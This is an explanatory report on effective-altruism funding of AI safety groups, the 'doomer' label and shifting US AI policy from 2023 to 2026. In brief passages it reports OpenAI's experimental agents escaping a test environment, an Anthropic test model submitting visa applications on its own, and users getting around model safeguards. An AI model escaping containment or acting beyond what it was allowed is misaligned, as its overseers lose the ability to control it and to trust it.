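In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy "effectively created" in 2022. A 1970 law allows such arrangements, and other organizations also fund congressional fellows.

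Horizon fellows worked for both parties. Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, relied on the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young for AI legislation. Each of the three had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who was planning a licensing system for AI companies. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

Politico documented the payments and placements, partly from Horizon's own website. It also documented Open Philanthropy's links to AI companies. The foundation gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, invested in Anthropic in 2021. The foundation also had a senior staff member on Anthropic's board, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

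Critics inferred that the fellows would steer Congress toward distant catastrophes and away from rules on present harms, and that this would help OpenAI and Anthropic. They based this on the fellows' positions and their funder's interests, not on any clause a fellow had written for a company's benefit. Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy, and a Senate Commerce Committee aide said the fellow there had worked mostly on a semiconductor law. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan.

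Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said the foundation had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the program did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their views on AI risk or direct fellows to particular offices. But in a 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared the foundation's interest in "global catastrophic risks", although it also welcomed ideological diversity. Zwetsloot did not say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

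The article's reporting on RAND came closer to showing an attempt to shape a law. Open Philanthropy gave the think tank $5.5 million in April 2023 for work on AI risks and $10 million in May for biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend both grants as he saw fit. He had worked in the Biden White House and later in 2023 joined the trust that helps govern Anthropic.

That April, RAND scientist Jeff Alstott emailed a detailed AI licensing proposal to members of another philanthropic network. He wrote that about 40 congressional staffers from both parties had already seen it, and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said that the document was unfinished and that funders could not influence its analysis. Unpublished drafts circulate routinely in Washington, but a staffer who received this one from a RAND expert might have taken it for neutral advice without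 knowing who had just given RAND millions of dollars to study the subject.

Within days, Lazzaro (2023) gave Fortune's readers a simpler version of the story in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, saying that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence". Horizon had, however, published the names of the institutions where its fellows worked.

### How the charge moved to the right

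The main critics in Politico's reporting were researchers such as Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, who worried about biased algorithms and privacy. They feared that effective altruists would help AI companies escape useful rules. Republicans later complained that effective altruists would burden AI companies with too many rules, and they could cite the same grants as the earlier critics.

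In November 2024, Senator Ted Cruz wrote to the attorney general, Merrick Garland, asking whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute, had tried to influence American policy without registering as a foreign agent. The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026) repeated the charge in a broader form. It listed money from foreign billionaires alongside Chinese state media as "vectors" of influence, though listing them together does not show that they worked together.

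In November 2025, David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's distrust of AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*). His claim relied on the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of organizations concerned with AI risk and traced more than $1 billion to a few donors. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

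That comparison cannot show that donors caused the difference, because the two countries differ in many other ways. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people feared cheating, bias and job loss, which the billionaires did not talk about. His argument was stronger in 2025 than it is now. By September 2026, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to a Politico poll, though by then they had also heard such warnings from the heads of AI companies.

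OpenAI, meanwhile, wanted to know whether Elon Musk was secretly funding nonprofits that had criticized its plan to restructure. Musk was suing the company over the plan, and in 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed several of these groups, including Encode, the youth group that had backed California's SB 1047, and the Midas Project, a small watchdog. Both denied taking his money. OpenAI had some reason to ask Encode, which had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block the restructuring. But Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said the subpoena also demanded its communications about SB 53, the state's later safety bill. Those communications would reveal much more about Encode's lobbying than about Musk.

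### The September 2026 campaign

Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation on September 8, 2026, drew wide attention to warnings about AI, and the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. The administration responded by attacking effective altruism, the movement it associated with those warnings. A Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and the White House reposted it. Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*).

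The following week, a memo by a Trump political adviser outside the White House circulated inside it. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy and reported on it in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. The adviser wrote that effective altruism put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families", a reference to the movement's work on animal welfare, and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a builder of the movement's network. The adviser also mentioned Bankman-Fried, and brought up abortion and veganism without directly tying either to Amodei.

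The administration said it opposed effective altruism because the movement's approach to safety would let China win the AI race. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) offered another explanation, that opponents of regulation were using culture-war language to discredit public worry before it led to legislation. The timing fits both this explanation and the simpler one that officials disliked the movement and had a new reason to say so.

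Conservative media focused on the money. On September 17, Crozier (2026) argued in the Washington Examiner article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that organizations warning about AI depended on Anthropic's allies. An earlier Examiner article, *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, reported that donors to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism included Open Philanthropy and other funders with strong links to effective altruism. Tarbell pays reporters' salaries while they work at outlets such as Bloomberg, TIME and the Guardian. The arrangement resembles Horizon's, and the inference from funding to influence is similarly weak. A donor who pays for a reporter's job may affect which subjects a newsroom covers, but the payment does not show that the donor influenced a particular story.

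### What the billions count

The largest number in the campaign came from *The $43 Billion Machine*, by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group. The number combined $5.9 billion that donors had already given with $37.8 billion they had pledged. The donors were wealthy effective altruists and "the people behind Anthropic", which included the company's investors and employees, who may not be effective altruists.

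Other totals are much smaller. Pirate Wires' *misanthropic altruism*, which is just as hostile to the movement, put the 2025 spending of six aligned grantmakers at $1.25 billion.

| Amount | Who reported it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Over $1 billion | Weiss-Blatt, in Roytburg | Donors' spending on extreme AI risks |
| $1.25 billion | Pirate Wires | Grants by six funders in 2025 |
| $5.9 billion | Bull Moose Project | Money already given by effective altruist donors and people behind Anthropic |
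| $611 million | Bull Moose Project | Political giving by the same people |
| $37.8 billion | Bull Moose Project | Public pledges of future giving |

These figures measure different things, and the differences were blurred in the retelling. The Bull Moose Project's press release described the whole $6 billion as spending "in support of Democrats and left-wing causes", but the group's own figure for political giving is about a tenth of that. The rest is partisan only if charitable work counts as a left-wing cause, and effective altruists' traditional charities include malaria prevention.

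The pledges are even harder to treat as a political budget. Anthropic's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares in the company, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. The value of that pledge depends on the share price, and many kinds of nonprofit hope to benefit from it.

The Bull Moose Project calculated that 99.8% of the political money went to one side, but a New York Post column quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* gave the figure as 99.8% of the candidates. The column also quoted the director of Build American AI, an industry-backed nonprofit, complaining about a "huge ecosystem pushing AI doomerism".

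The remaining 0.2% is about $1.2 million, far less than the Anthropic-funded Public First Action had sent to its network's Republican super PAC by the end of September. The tally may predate those transfers or classify them differently. It is still plausible that these donors strongly favor Democrats, and a Republican official may reasonably care about that.

### Which charges hold up?

The charge that funding is concentrated is largely true. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy had funded CSET almost entirely, with $55 million before its launch in 2019 and $42 million in 2021. Weiss-Blatt's map traces hundreds of organizations to a few donors, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest. Defenders answer that the recipients disagree with one another, and that a risk can be real even if the people worried about it are rich. Both replies are fair, but a congressional office that receives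 a letter from ten safety groups should know if they share a funder, because the ten signatures are then weaker evidence that the view is widely held.

The industry's political money is concentrated too, so concentration alone is not a reason to distrust only one side. Gage lists $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz for Leading the Future, and another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna.

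Undisclosed influence is harder to establish, because much of the network was public. Open Philanthropy, for instance, published its grants and a description of the fellowship. The stronger complaint is that the people fellows work with may not know about these ties, since a senator is unlikely to search a foundation's grants database before reading a fellow's memo. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, told Politico that there should be "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from".

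Forlini cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of effective altruists placed themselves on the left. The survey came from the movement's own online forum, so it may not represent everyone who shares its ideas, but the imbalance is large. Critics have used this imbalance to dismiss technical experts as partisans. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) objects that the head of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has advocated open borders. It adds that METR collaborates with RAND, which gets more than half its money from the federal government.

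An evaluator's views on immigration are poor evidence of whether its tests of an AI model are sound. The link to RAND is even weaker evidence, since the Trump administration was paying RAND in 2026. Safety proposals can also attract support well beyond effective altruism. Steve Bannon, for example, has called for mandatory model reviews. However, Republican staffers cannot easily check a group's tests, so they may judge them by the politics of the group's staff, as Democratic staffers do with groups on the right.

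### Do the donors' companies benefit?

The most serious charge concerns money that safety donors could make from AI. In 2023, the dispute was over licensing. Raji argued that only a few companies could afford to meet licensing requirements, which would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competitors. Levine replied that rules for frontier models would impose costs on those same companies and leave smaller ones alone. Levine's argument is stronger if the rule exempts smaller developers, and Raji's is stronger if every newcomer must buy a license. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark expressed doubts about licensing, saying in June 2023 that it looked "like picking winners".

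By 2026 the possible conflict of interest had grown as Anthropic's value rose. In a post on X, Bass (2026) claimed that Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, held Anthropic shares that had risen from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months. Bass concluded that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll" because it depended on funders who would suffer if the company failed. That description is inaccurate, since a funder's investment in Anthropic does not mean the company pays METR, and no independent source has confirmed Bass's figures. But the concern about a conflict of interest does not depend on the exact amount.

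Moskovitz told Politico in 2023 that any return on the Anthropic investment would go back into philanthropy. That addresses the suspicion that he would profit personally, but a foundation can still give more to the groups it supports if its shares rise in value. Those groups then have a reason, even if they never act on it, to prefer policies that help Anthropic.

People who work on AI safety have raised the same problem. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee and another major safety donor, are "pretty leveraged into AI". Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, goes further and wants people outside the movement to lead. Williams thinks effective altruists are too friendly to AI companies to restrain them, which is almost the reverse of the Pentagon's complaint.

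Anthropic says good governance requires more scrutiny of all AI companies, including itself, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Rules that cost Anthropic money could still give it an advantage if they cost its rivals more. Sacks, who launched an AI super PAC according to the newspaper, and Leading the Future's donors also face the question of whether they would benefit from the light rules they favor.

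### Who organized whom?

Each side has used similar evidence to accuse the other of coordination. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published in the conservative Stanford Review, Wang (2026) describes a "premeditated effort" linking three events of that summer: the escape of OpenAI's experimental agents from a test environment, a letter in which about 1,300 AI company employees called for slower development, and Coxon's resignation. Two nonprofits, Encode and Guidelight AI Standards, helped organize the letter. Wang links Guidelight's leaders to effective altruism, citing their past jobs, forum accounts and donations.

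Some of these links are weak. Wang notes that Page Hedley of Guidelight had worked for Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's fund, but Hedley was a director there from 2024 to 2025, after FTX had collapsed. The agents' escape was also a real security failure that OpenAI itself disclosed. Advocates who already wanted a slowdown would naturally use it, just as their opponents used Coxon's resignation.

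Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argues that Coxon had worried about advanced AI long before joining the industry and announced the resignation with a network's help. Goertzel, an AI researcher, still thinks the fear was heartfelt. News accounts said Coxon left two months before receiving company shares. If so, Coxon gave up those shares by resigning, which is better evidence of sincerity than a press release would be, even if others helped with publicity.

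In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) examined the attacks on safety groups by using keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X. Johnston identified dozens of accounts promoting the attacks and sorted their posts into nine kinds of argument, all of which became much more common immediately after Coxon resigned. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz or other opponents of regulation. Others had no known industry ties, and a few belonged to people on the left who regard safety fears as company hype.

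This is good evidence that interested parties amplified the backlash, but weaker evidence that they planned it together, since independent critics reacting to the same news would produce a similar jump. Johnston also searched for accounts that were making the attacks, so the sample cannot show what share of all criticism came from the industry. Johnston is not a neutral observer either, having founded the Midas Project, one of the groups OpenAI had subpoenaed. Wang and Johnston both establish that people with shared interests knew and helped one another, but neither has found instructions, payments for particular posts or a common plan.

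### Disclosure, distance and a new name

Some safety groups, including Encode, CSET and ARI, have responded by publishing their funders. Critics can use these disclosures against them, as Wang did to connect Encode to effective altruism. Secrecy would probably have hurt Encode more, since a reporter who uncovers a hidden donor can accuse a group of concealing the money as well as taking it.

Others have distanced themselves from the movement's name. Daniela Amodei said in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology," and Anthropic's Amanda Askell said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization," according to Curi and Caputo. Dario Amodei has also denied being a member. These denials may be accurate, because people can share a movement's donors and concerns without belonging to it. But critics who define membership by funding and friendship are unlikely to accept them, and Anthropic's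 early investors and family ties are documented.

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It said it had begun to advise many donors besides Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and wanted a name that suited this wider role. It may also have wanted to escape years of bad publicity, though that is conjecture. Sacks's attack earlier that month is an unlikely cause, since organizations usually need longer than that to choose a new name. The change gave little protection, as critics in 2026 attached the old accusations to the new name.

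Coefficient Giving's $36 million grant supports Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the OpenAI agents' escape. Finding new donors would do more than a new name to answer the charge that funding comes from too few sources, but much of the new money comes from AI companies' success. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that the next wave of such funding depended on two AI companies going public. Anthropic has since done so. A safety group that replaces Moskovitz's grants with gifts from Anthropic's newly rich employees will have more donors, but a skeptical official could still say that its budget depends on one company.

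## Did the "doomer" label cost groups access to officials?

The label by itself probably did little to reduce AI safety groups' access to officials. There is no public record of an official refusing a meeting, an appointment or a proposal because the person asking was a "doomer". Safety groups did lose influence in 2024 and 2025, but mostly because of industry lobbying and a new president. In 2026 the Trump administration revived one of their main ideas, government review of new models, a few months before the president began attacking doomers himself.

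### From an internet meme to a White House insult

By 2018, users of the message board 4chan were sharing a cartoon of the "doomer", a man in his twenties who had given up on the world. In arguments about climate change, a doomer is someone who thinks it is too late to act. The word doesn't fit AI safety groups well, since an organization that lobbies for testing rules presumably thinks the rules would help.

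By 2023, people worried about AI were arguing over whether to accept the "doomer" label. Some had made it easier to apply by exchanging their "p(doom)", a personal estimate of the chance of catastrophe, to start conversations. Others in the movement complained that this made people with different views look like a single group, so opponents could dismiss them all as soon as one of them argued badly.

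Some early critics came from outside the right and the industry. Salon (2024) ran an essay arguing that the loudest doomers had done more to speed up advanced AI than the people who openly wanted it faster. Its first example was Jaan Tallinn, the safety donor. The essay accused doomers of helping to start the race they warned about, a complaint not tied to either party.

David Sacks brought the word "doomer" into the White House. In August 2025, Fortune's *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (2025) described him as siding with those who think humans are still in control of AI. He made his "Doomer Industrial Complex" remark in November. By January 2026 he was complaining about much more than predictions of extinction. Bove (2026), in *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*, reports that Sacks called American pessimism about AI a "self-inflicted injury"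 and cited state AI laws and Bernie Sanders's proposed pause on data centers among his examples.

Industry-backed super PACs used the label similarly, accusing doomers of holding back American progress and promoting rules that would favor Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. Then, on September 14, 2026, Trump made the issue partisan when he grouped AI doomerism with the Russia investigation, climate change and his own impeachments, and accused Democrats of stoking the panic (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*).

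By then the label covered many people who had never predicted extinction, and officials were applying it to people they already opposed. This makes its effect hard to measure. If someone called a doomer cannot get a meeting, the label may be the reason, or an earlier disagreement may explain both the label and the refusal.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The most damaging use of the label came after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that industry insiders, including Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". A Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on how superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity.

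A post about a book is weak evidence of what caused an attack, and it is no evidence about the many groups that want model testing and had no part in the book. Lehane had good reason to be alarmed, but he also speaks for a company whose president helps fund the main super PAC opposing those groups.

The accusation could still affect access, because a congressional aide can much more easily defend meeting people whose forecasts sound strange than meeting people whom a large company has linked to violence. But no office or agency has publicly said it turned a group away because of the attack.

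### Access before the change of president

The word "doomer" was already in use in 2023, but safety advocates still had about as much access as any new policy community could hope for. Open Philanthropy paid for fellows in the offices of senators from both parties, some advocates attended the Senate's AI forums, and a RAND scientist's licensing proposal circulated among congressional staff. The Biden administration also adopted some of what they wanted. It ordered companies to test their models for safety and share the results before release, and in November it had the Commerce Department create the AI Safety Institute.

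The mood in Congress changed in 2024. Politico, which had exposed the fellowships, described a loosely coordinated lobbying campaign led by IBM and Meta. The campaign also included the chipmaker Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz, smaller AI companies and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. It presented AI more as a business opportunity than as an existential danger, and warned that strict safety rules would hand America's lead in AI to China.

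In 2023, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said that frontier models left him "freaked out", and he called for regulation. A year later, as co-chair of the House AI task force, he was not convinced that Congress needed to crack down on advanced AI. He told Politico that being scared was not enough reason to legislate, and that he would first have to know what danger a law was meant to prevent.

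Lieu was still listening to safety advocates, but he wanted them to be more specific. Any legislator might ask the same of a group that had never been called "doomer". His doubts also did not become opposition. By June 2026 he was helping to lead the House Democratic commission that called a draft federal AI framework too weak.

His Republican co-chair, Jay Obernolte, came closer to mocking the doomer image. He called licensing "the wrong path" and said the possible harms of AI did not include "an army of evil robots". That image may have made the safety case easier to dismiss, though this is a guess. Politico did document lobbying, reporting that Obernolte's comments on the growing skepticism in Congress came after months of conversations with IBM and its allies.

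The 2024 shift is useful evidence because a change of party cannot explain it. The president and the party in control of each chamber were the same as in 2023. Lobbying can explain part of the shift, and so can the weakness Lieu pointed to, which was that groups in early 2024 were asking for rules against harms that no existing model had caused.

### The new administration in 2025

Trump revoked Biden's testing order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, Vance also suggested that companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, complained that international efforts to govern AI kept up "a general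 atmosphere of fear".

In June 2025 the Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the name of its AI testing body, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that national security had been a pretext for "censorship and regulations" for too long. CAISI continued to evaluate commercial AI systems, so groups that knew how to test models still had an agency to talk to, although it was less welcoming than before.

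These officials' objections did not depend on the word "doomer". Lutnick complained about censorship and Vance about excessive regulation, both standard Republican objections to the previous administration. The revocation and the renaming also came before Sacks's public campaign against doomers, so it cannot have caused them. The change of party in power better explains what happened in 2025.

Senior officials also seem to have been reading what doomers wrote. *The AI doomers are getting doomier* (2025) notes that Vance said he had read "AI 2027", a long and alarming scenario of how AI might develop, whose lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI. Reading a report is much less than inviting its authors in, but Vance probably wouldn't have mentioned it publicly if any association with doomers were embarrassing.

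### Why Collin Burns lost the CAISI job

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed Burns out after four days because of ties to Anthropic. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* cites an account in The Hill that gives the same reason and attributes the decision to the White House.

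The Commerce Department gave a milder account. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Burns was still onboarding when the department picked someone else, and that an official thanked Burns for being willing to serve. The accounts differ on whether Burns had started, but neither mentions doomerism.

Ties to Anthropic were a specific problem that spring. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a "supply chain risk". The government was defending that designation in court. Even an administration that liked Anthropic might have hesitated to put a recent Anthropic employee in charge of testing the company's models.

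Commerce had also chosen Burns when that career was already public. If a background in AI safety were disqualifying, the department would have had no reason to begin onboarding. Separating the two explanations would require a candidate with the same opinions and a different employer, and there was none.

The case can still hurt policy groups indirectly. Anthropic's early money came partly from donors who also support many safety groups, and people move between the company and the nonprofits. An official who avoids anyone with Anthropic ties will therefore also avoid some safety groups, whether or not they are called "doomers".

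CAISI's leadership remained unstable after Burns. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, took over in April and resigned in July. Axios's *Trump AI security agency head resigns* quotes a Commerce official as saying the appointment was always meant to be temporary. Arvind Raman, the head of CAISI's parent agency, became acting director. According to PYMNTS, when the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing cyber vulnerabilities, it did not name CAISI among the agencies involved. Groups that had spent years building a relationship with the testing body therefore had trouble finding a lasting contact there, but the "doomer" label had nothing to do with Fall's departure.

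### The reversal after Claude Mythos

Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos only to selected organizations because it was so good at exploiting software flaws. By May 2026 the White House was opposing Anthropic's plan to expand access from roughly 50 companies to 120, and officials were discussing a formal government review of new models. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI early access to their models. Platformer noted that this looked much like the Biden policy Trump had revoked, and that the "doomer industrial complex" now included federal agencies. The columnist disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, but the facts about the review came from the New York Times and the companies.

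Sacks had stepped down as AI czar in March, before the alarm over Mythos, so the effects of his departure and of the alarm are hard to separate. His departure removed the best-placed opponent of such a review, although he kept advising the president. But the officials who gained influence were not known as allies of the safety movement. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* lists Lutnick, who had announced the renaming, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Wiles had not usually worked on AI but took an interest when Bessent raised what Mythos could do to the financial sector.

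Companies could reach officials faster than nonprofits could. In June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned Bessent on a Thursday to warn that users could get around the safeguards on Anthropic's best models. By Friday night the government had imposed export controls, and Anthropic took the models offline, according to Axios' *They screwed us*. Even without the doomer label, a nonprofit with the same concern would have needed weeks to get a meeting with a Treasury secretary, if it got one at all.

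### The meeting that Amodei did not get

The closest thing to direct evidence of denied access concerns Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Some months before September 2026, members of Anthropic's team asked about a meeting between Amodei and Trump. A senior official told Curi and Caputo that White House officials advised against it because Amodei was "a little too weird" for the president.

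"Weird" may have been a polite way to say "doomer". Sources told the two reporters that Trump's allies saw Amodei as an easy target because of both his politics and his focus on safety, and that the White House thought Anthropic employed too many Biden-era liberals and "strange Californians". The official did not say which of these reasons was decisive. Hegseth mixed them too. In remarks quoted by Forlini, he made what sounds like a complaint about a contract, accusing effective altruists of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm" the military.

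Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also called for slower AI development in September 2026, but Trump's circle regarded Amodei as the chief spokesperson for AI safety, after several clashes with him that year. The other three executives' similar warnings did not draw the same attacks, which suggests that Amodei became the person most associated with doomerism because of Anthropic's disputes with the government.

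Even Anthropic kept talking to the government. In June, while its models were offline, three of its senior technical staff had a meeting scheduled at Commerce, and the company had others planned with the CIA and Kratsios. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company and the administration "just speak in different languages", which points to poor communication more than a lack of access.

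### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

Trump's attacks in September responded to a sudden rise in public alarm. Jacob Coxon's resignation post had passed 150 million views, and senior scientists at rival companies backed the warning, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. On September 11, Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* that Trump said he had no concerns about extinction. Three days later, on a call played to a technology conference in Los Angeles, Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax". His administration was quietly splitting over whether to rein in the technology, according to Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026).

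The public attacks did not keep Anthropic, their main target, out of the White House for long. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* records that Anthropic was among the companies at the signing of Trump's AI accord on September 29, five days after Curi and Caputo described the campaign against Amodei. This is weak evidence about nonprofits' access, because Trump needed the leading AI companies for an agreement about them and had no comparable need for a think tank.

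On October 4, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It promised to consult public interest groups and religious organizations as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its membership was not encouraging for safety groups. One vice chair is Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had attacked the push for AI safety a few weeks earlier, and *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists Sacks as a member.

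The agenda was closer to what safety groups wanted. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that at its first official meeting, on October 15, the task force commissioned a report on AI risk covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael is building a system for companies to report such incidents early. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, which safety groups usually seek.

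Less than a week after his party lost Congress, Trump said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). Eight weeks earlier he had written that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Safety groups were at least as easy to call doomers in November as in September, so the label cannot explain the change. The election is a more likely reason, though nothing proves it.

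### Which cause did the most?

| Cause | Best evidence for it | What it does not explain |
|---|---|---|
| Change of party | Trump revoked Biden's testing order on his first day | Lieu's doubts in 2024, under a Democratic president |
| Industry lobbying | Obernolte's remarks followed months of talks with IBM and its allies | The turn toward model review in 2026 |
| Company disputes | Burns lost the CAISI job over reported Anthropic ties | Safety groups' loss of influence in 2024 and 2025 |
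| New capabilities | Officials planned model reviews after Mythos | Trump's "hoax" remarks five months later |
| The label | Trump's allies singled out Amodei as the face of doomerism | Anthropic's place at the accord signing that same month |

Safety groups lost the most influence through party turnover, which ended policies they had already won. New AI capabilities did the most to restore attention to their ideas. Lobbying mattered most in Congress in 2024, and company disputes mattered mainly to people connected with Anthropic. The "doomer" label seems to have been used to attack people whom officials distrusted for other reasons. It may have deepened that distrust, but no decision in the record depended on the label.

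Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy instead blamed money for the damage. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money going to the opposing AI camps had polarized the field, so that policymakers either leaned into AI safety or, like the Trump administration, pushed back against it. Hickok's group works on civil rights and competes with the safety camp for officials' attention, but she has no obvious reason to play down the label.

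### What would prove that the label closed doors?

The simplest proof would be an email or a former aide's account showing that an office had turned a group down for being doomers. The closest public document is the memo that circulated in the White House in September. It said that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline", but nothing in Curi and Caputo's account suggests that it told anyone to refuse meetings.

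Calendars and witness lists could provide broader evidence. A researcher could compare groups that opponents had publicly called doomers with groups that had the same donors, party ties and proposals but not the label, and see whether invitations to the labeled groups fell after September 2026. An experiment would give cleaner evidence. Researchers could send congressional offices similar meeting requests, mention the label in a random half, and count the replies to each version.

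Steve Bannon and other Trump allies offer a rough comparison, because in May 2026 they asked for mandatory model review, which many safety groups also wanted. If offices welcomed Bannon's allies and ignored the safety groups, who was asking must have mattered, though party or funding could explain the difference instead of the "doomer" label.

No one has published any of these comparisons. That is only weak evidence that the label was harmless, because offices seldom explain why they ignored an email and groups have little reason to publicize a refusal. The task force may provide a better test. Its 120 days end in mid-February 2027, and by then it should be possible to see which public interest groups it consulted. If it consulted religious and consumer groups that want AI models tested, but not similarly funded groups that warn of extinction, there would be much more reason than there is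 now to suspect that the label reduced groups' access.

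## How do groups present AI safety to each party, and what does each framing cost?

AI policy groups tend to present safety rules as national security to Republicans, as a check on technology companies to Democrats, and as child protection to both. Polls find that majorities in both parties support testing advanced AI under all of these descriptions, so the framing probably affects what goes into a bill more than it affects whether voters like it.

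Framing means choosing which of a policy's consequences to emphasize. For example, a group might tell a senator that a testing law would stop terrorists and tell a parents' association that it would protect teenagers. This is framing if the law would do both, but if the law would do nothing for teenagers, the group is misleading the parents.

### One testing rule, written four ways

Suppose Congress is considering a rule requiring the most advanced AI models to pass independent tests before release. The fictional Potomac AI Project could open its letter of support in any of these ways.

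| Frame | Opening sentence | What testers would look for first |
|---|---|---|
| National security | "Experts should check that a new model can't help terrorists make a biological weapon or help China attack our power grid." | Help with weapons and cyberattacks |
| Consumer protection | "A drug company can't sell a medicine on its own word that it is safe, and Big Tech shouldn't be able to either." | Defects, fraud and false claims |
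| Child and family protection | "Parents should know that someone has checked a chatbot before their children confide in it." | Self-harm advice, sexual content, emotional dependence |
| Prevention of catastrophe | "No company should release a system smarter than people until it has shown that people can control it." | Deception, escape and resistance to shutdown |

The last column shows how a frame can change the policy. A legislator who votes for testing to protect children will expect tests for self-harm advice, and may not notice if the final bill leaves out biological weapons. The frame also affects when tests are needed. Testing just before release is early enough to protect customers, but a group worried about loss of control needs tests during development too, because OpenAI's experimental agents escaped from a test environment.

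Groups often use several frames. The AI Policy Institute says voters see advanced chips "primarily as a national security concern", but it also polls them on losing control of AI. ARI has asked Republicans about terrorists and about Big Tech in the same survey. The Institute for Family Studies, which puts children and families first, also writes that testing would "proactively protect Americans from harmful uses" of AI. The campaign group PauseAI UK is the most direct about catastrophe, writing in *One year of PauseAI UK* that public pressure "might be the only way that humanity avoids extinction."

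### Which version do voters prefer?

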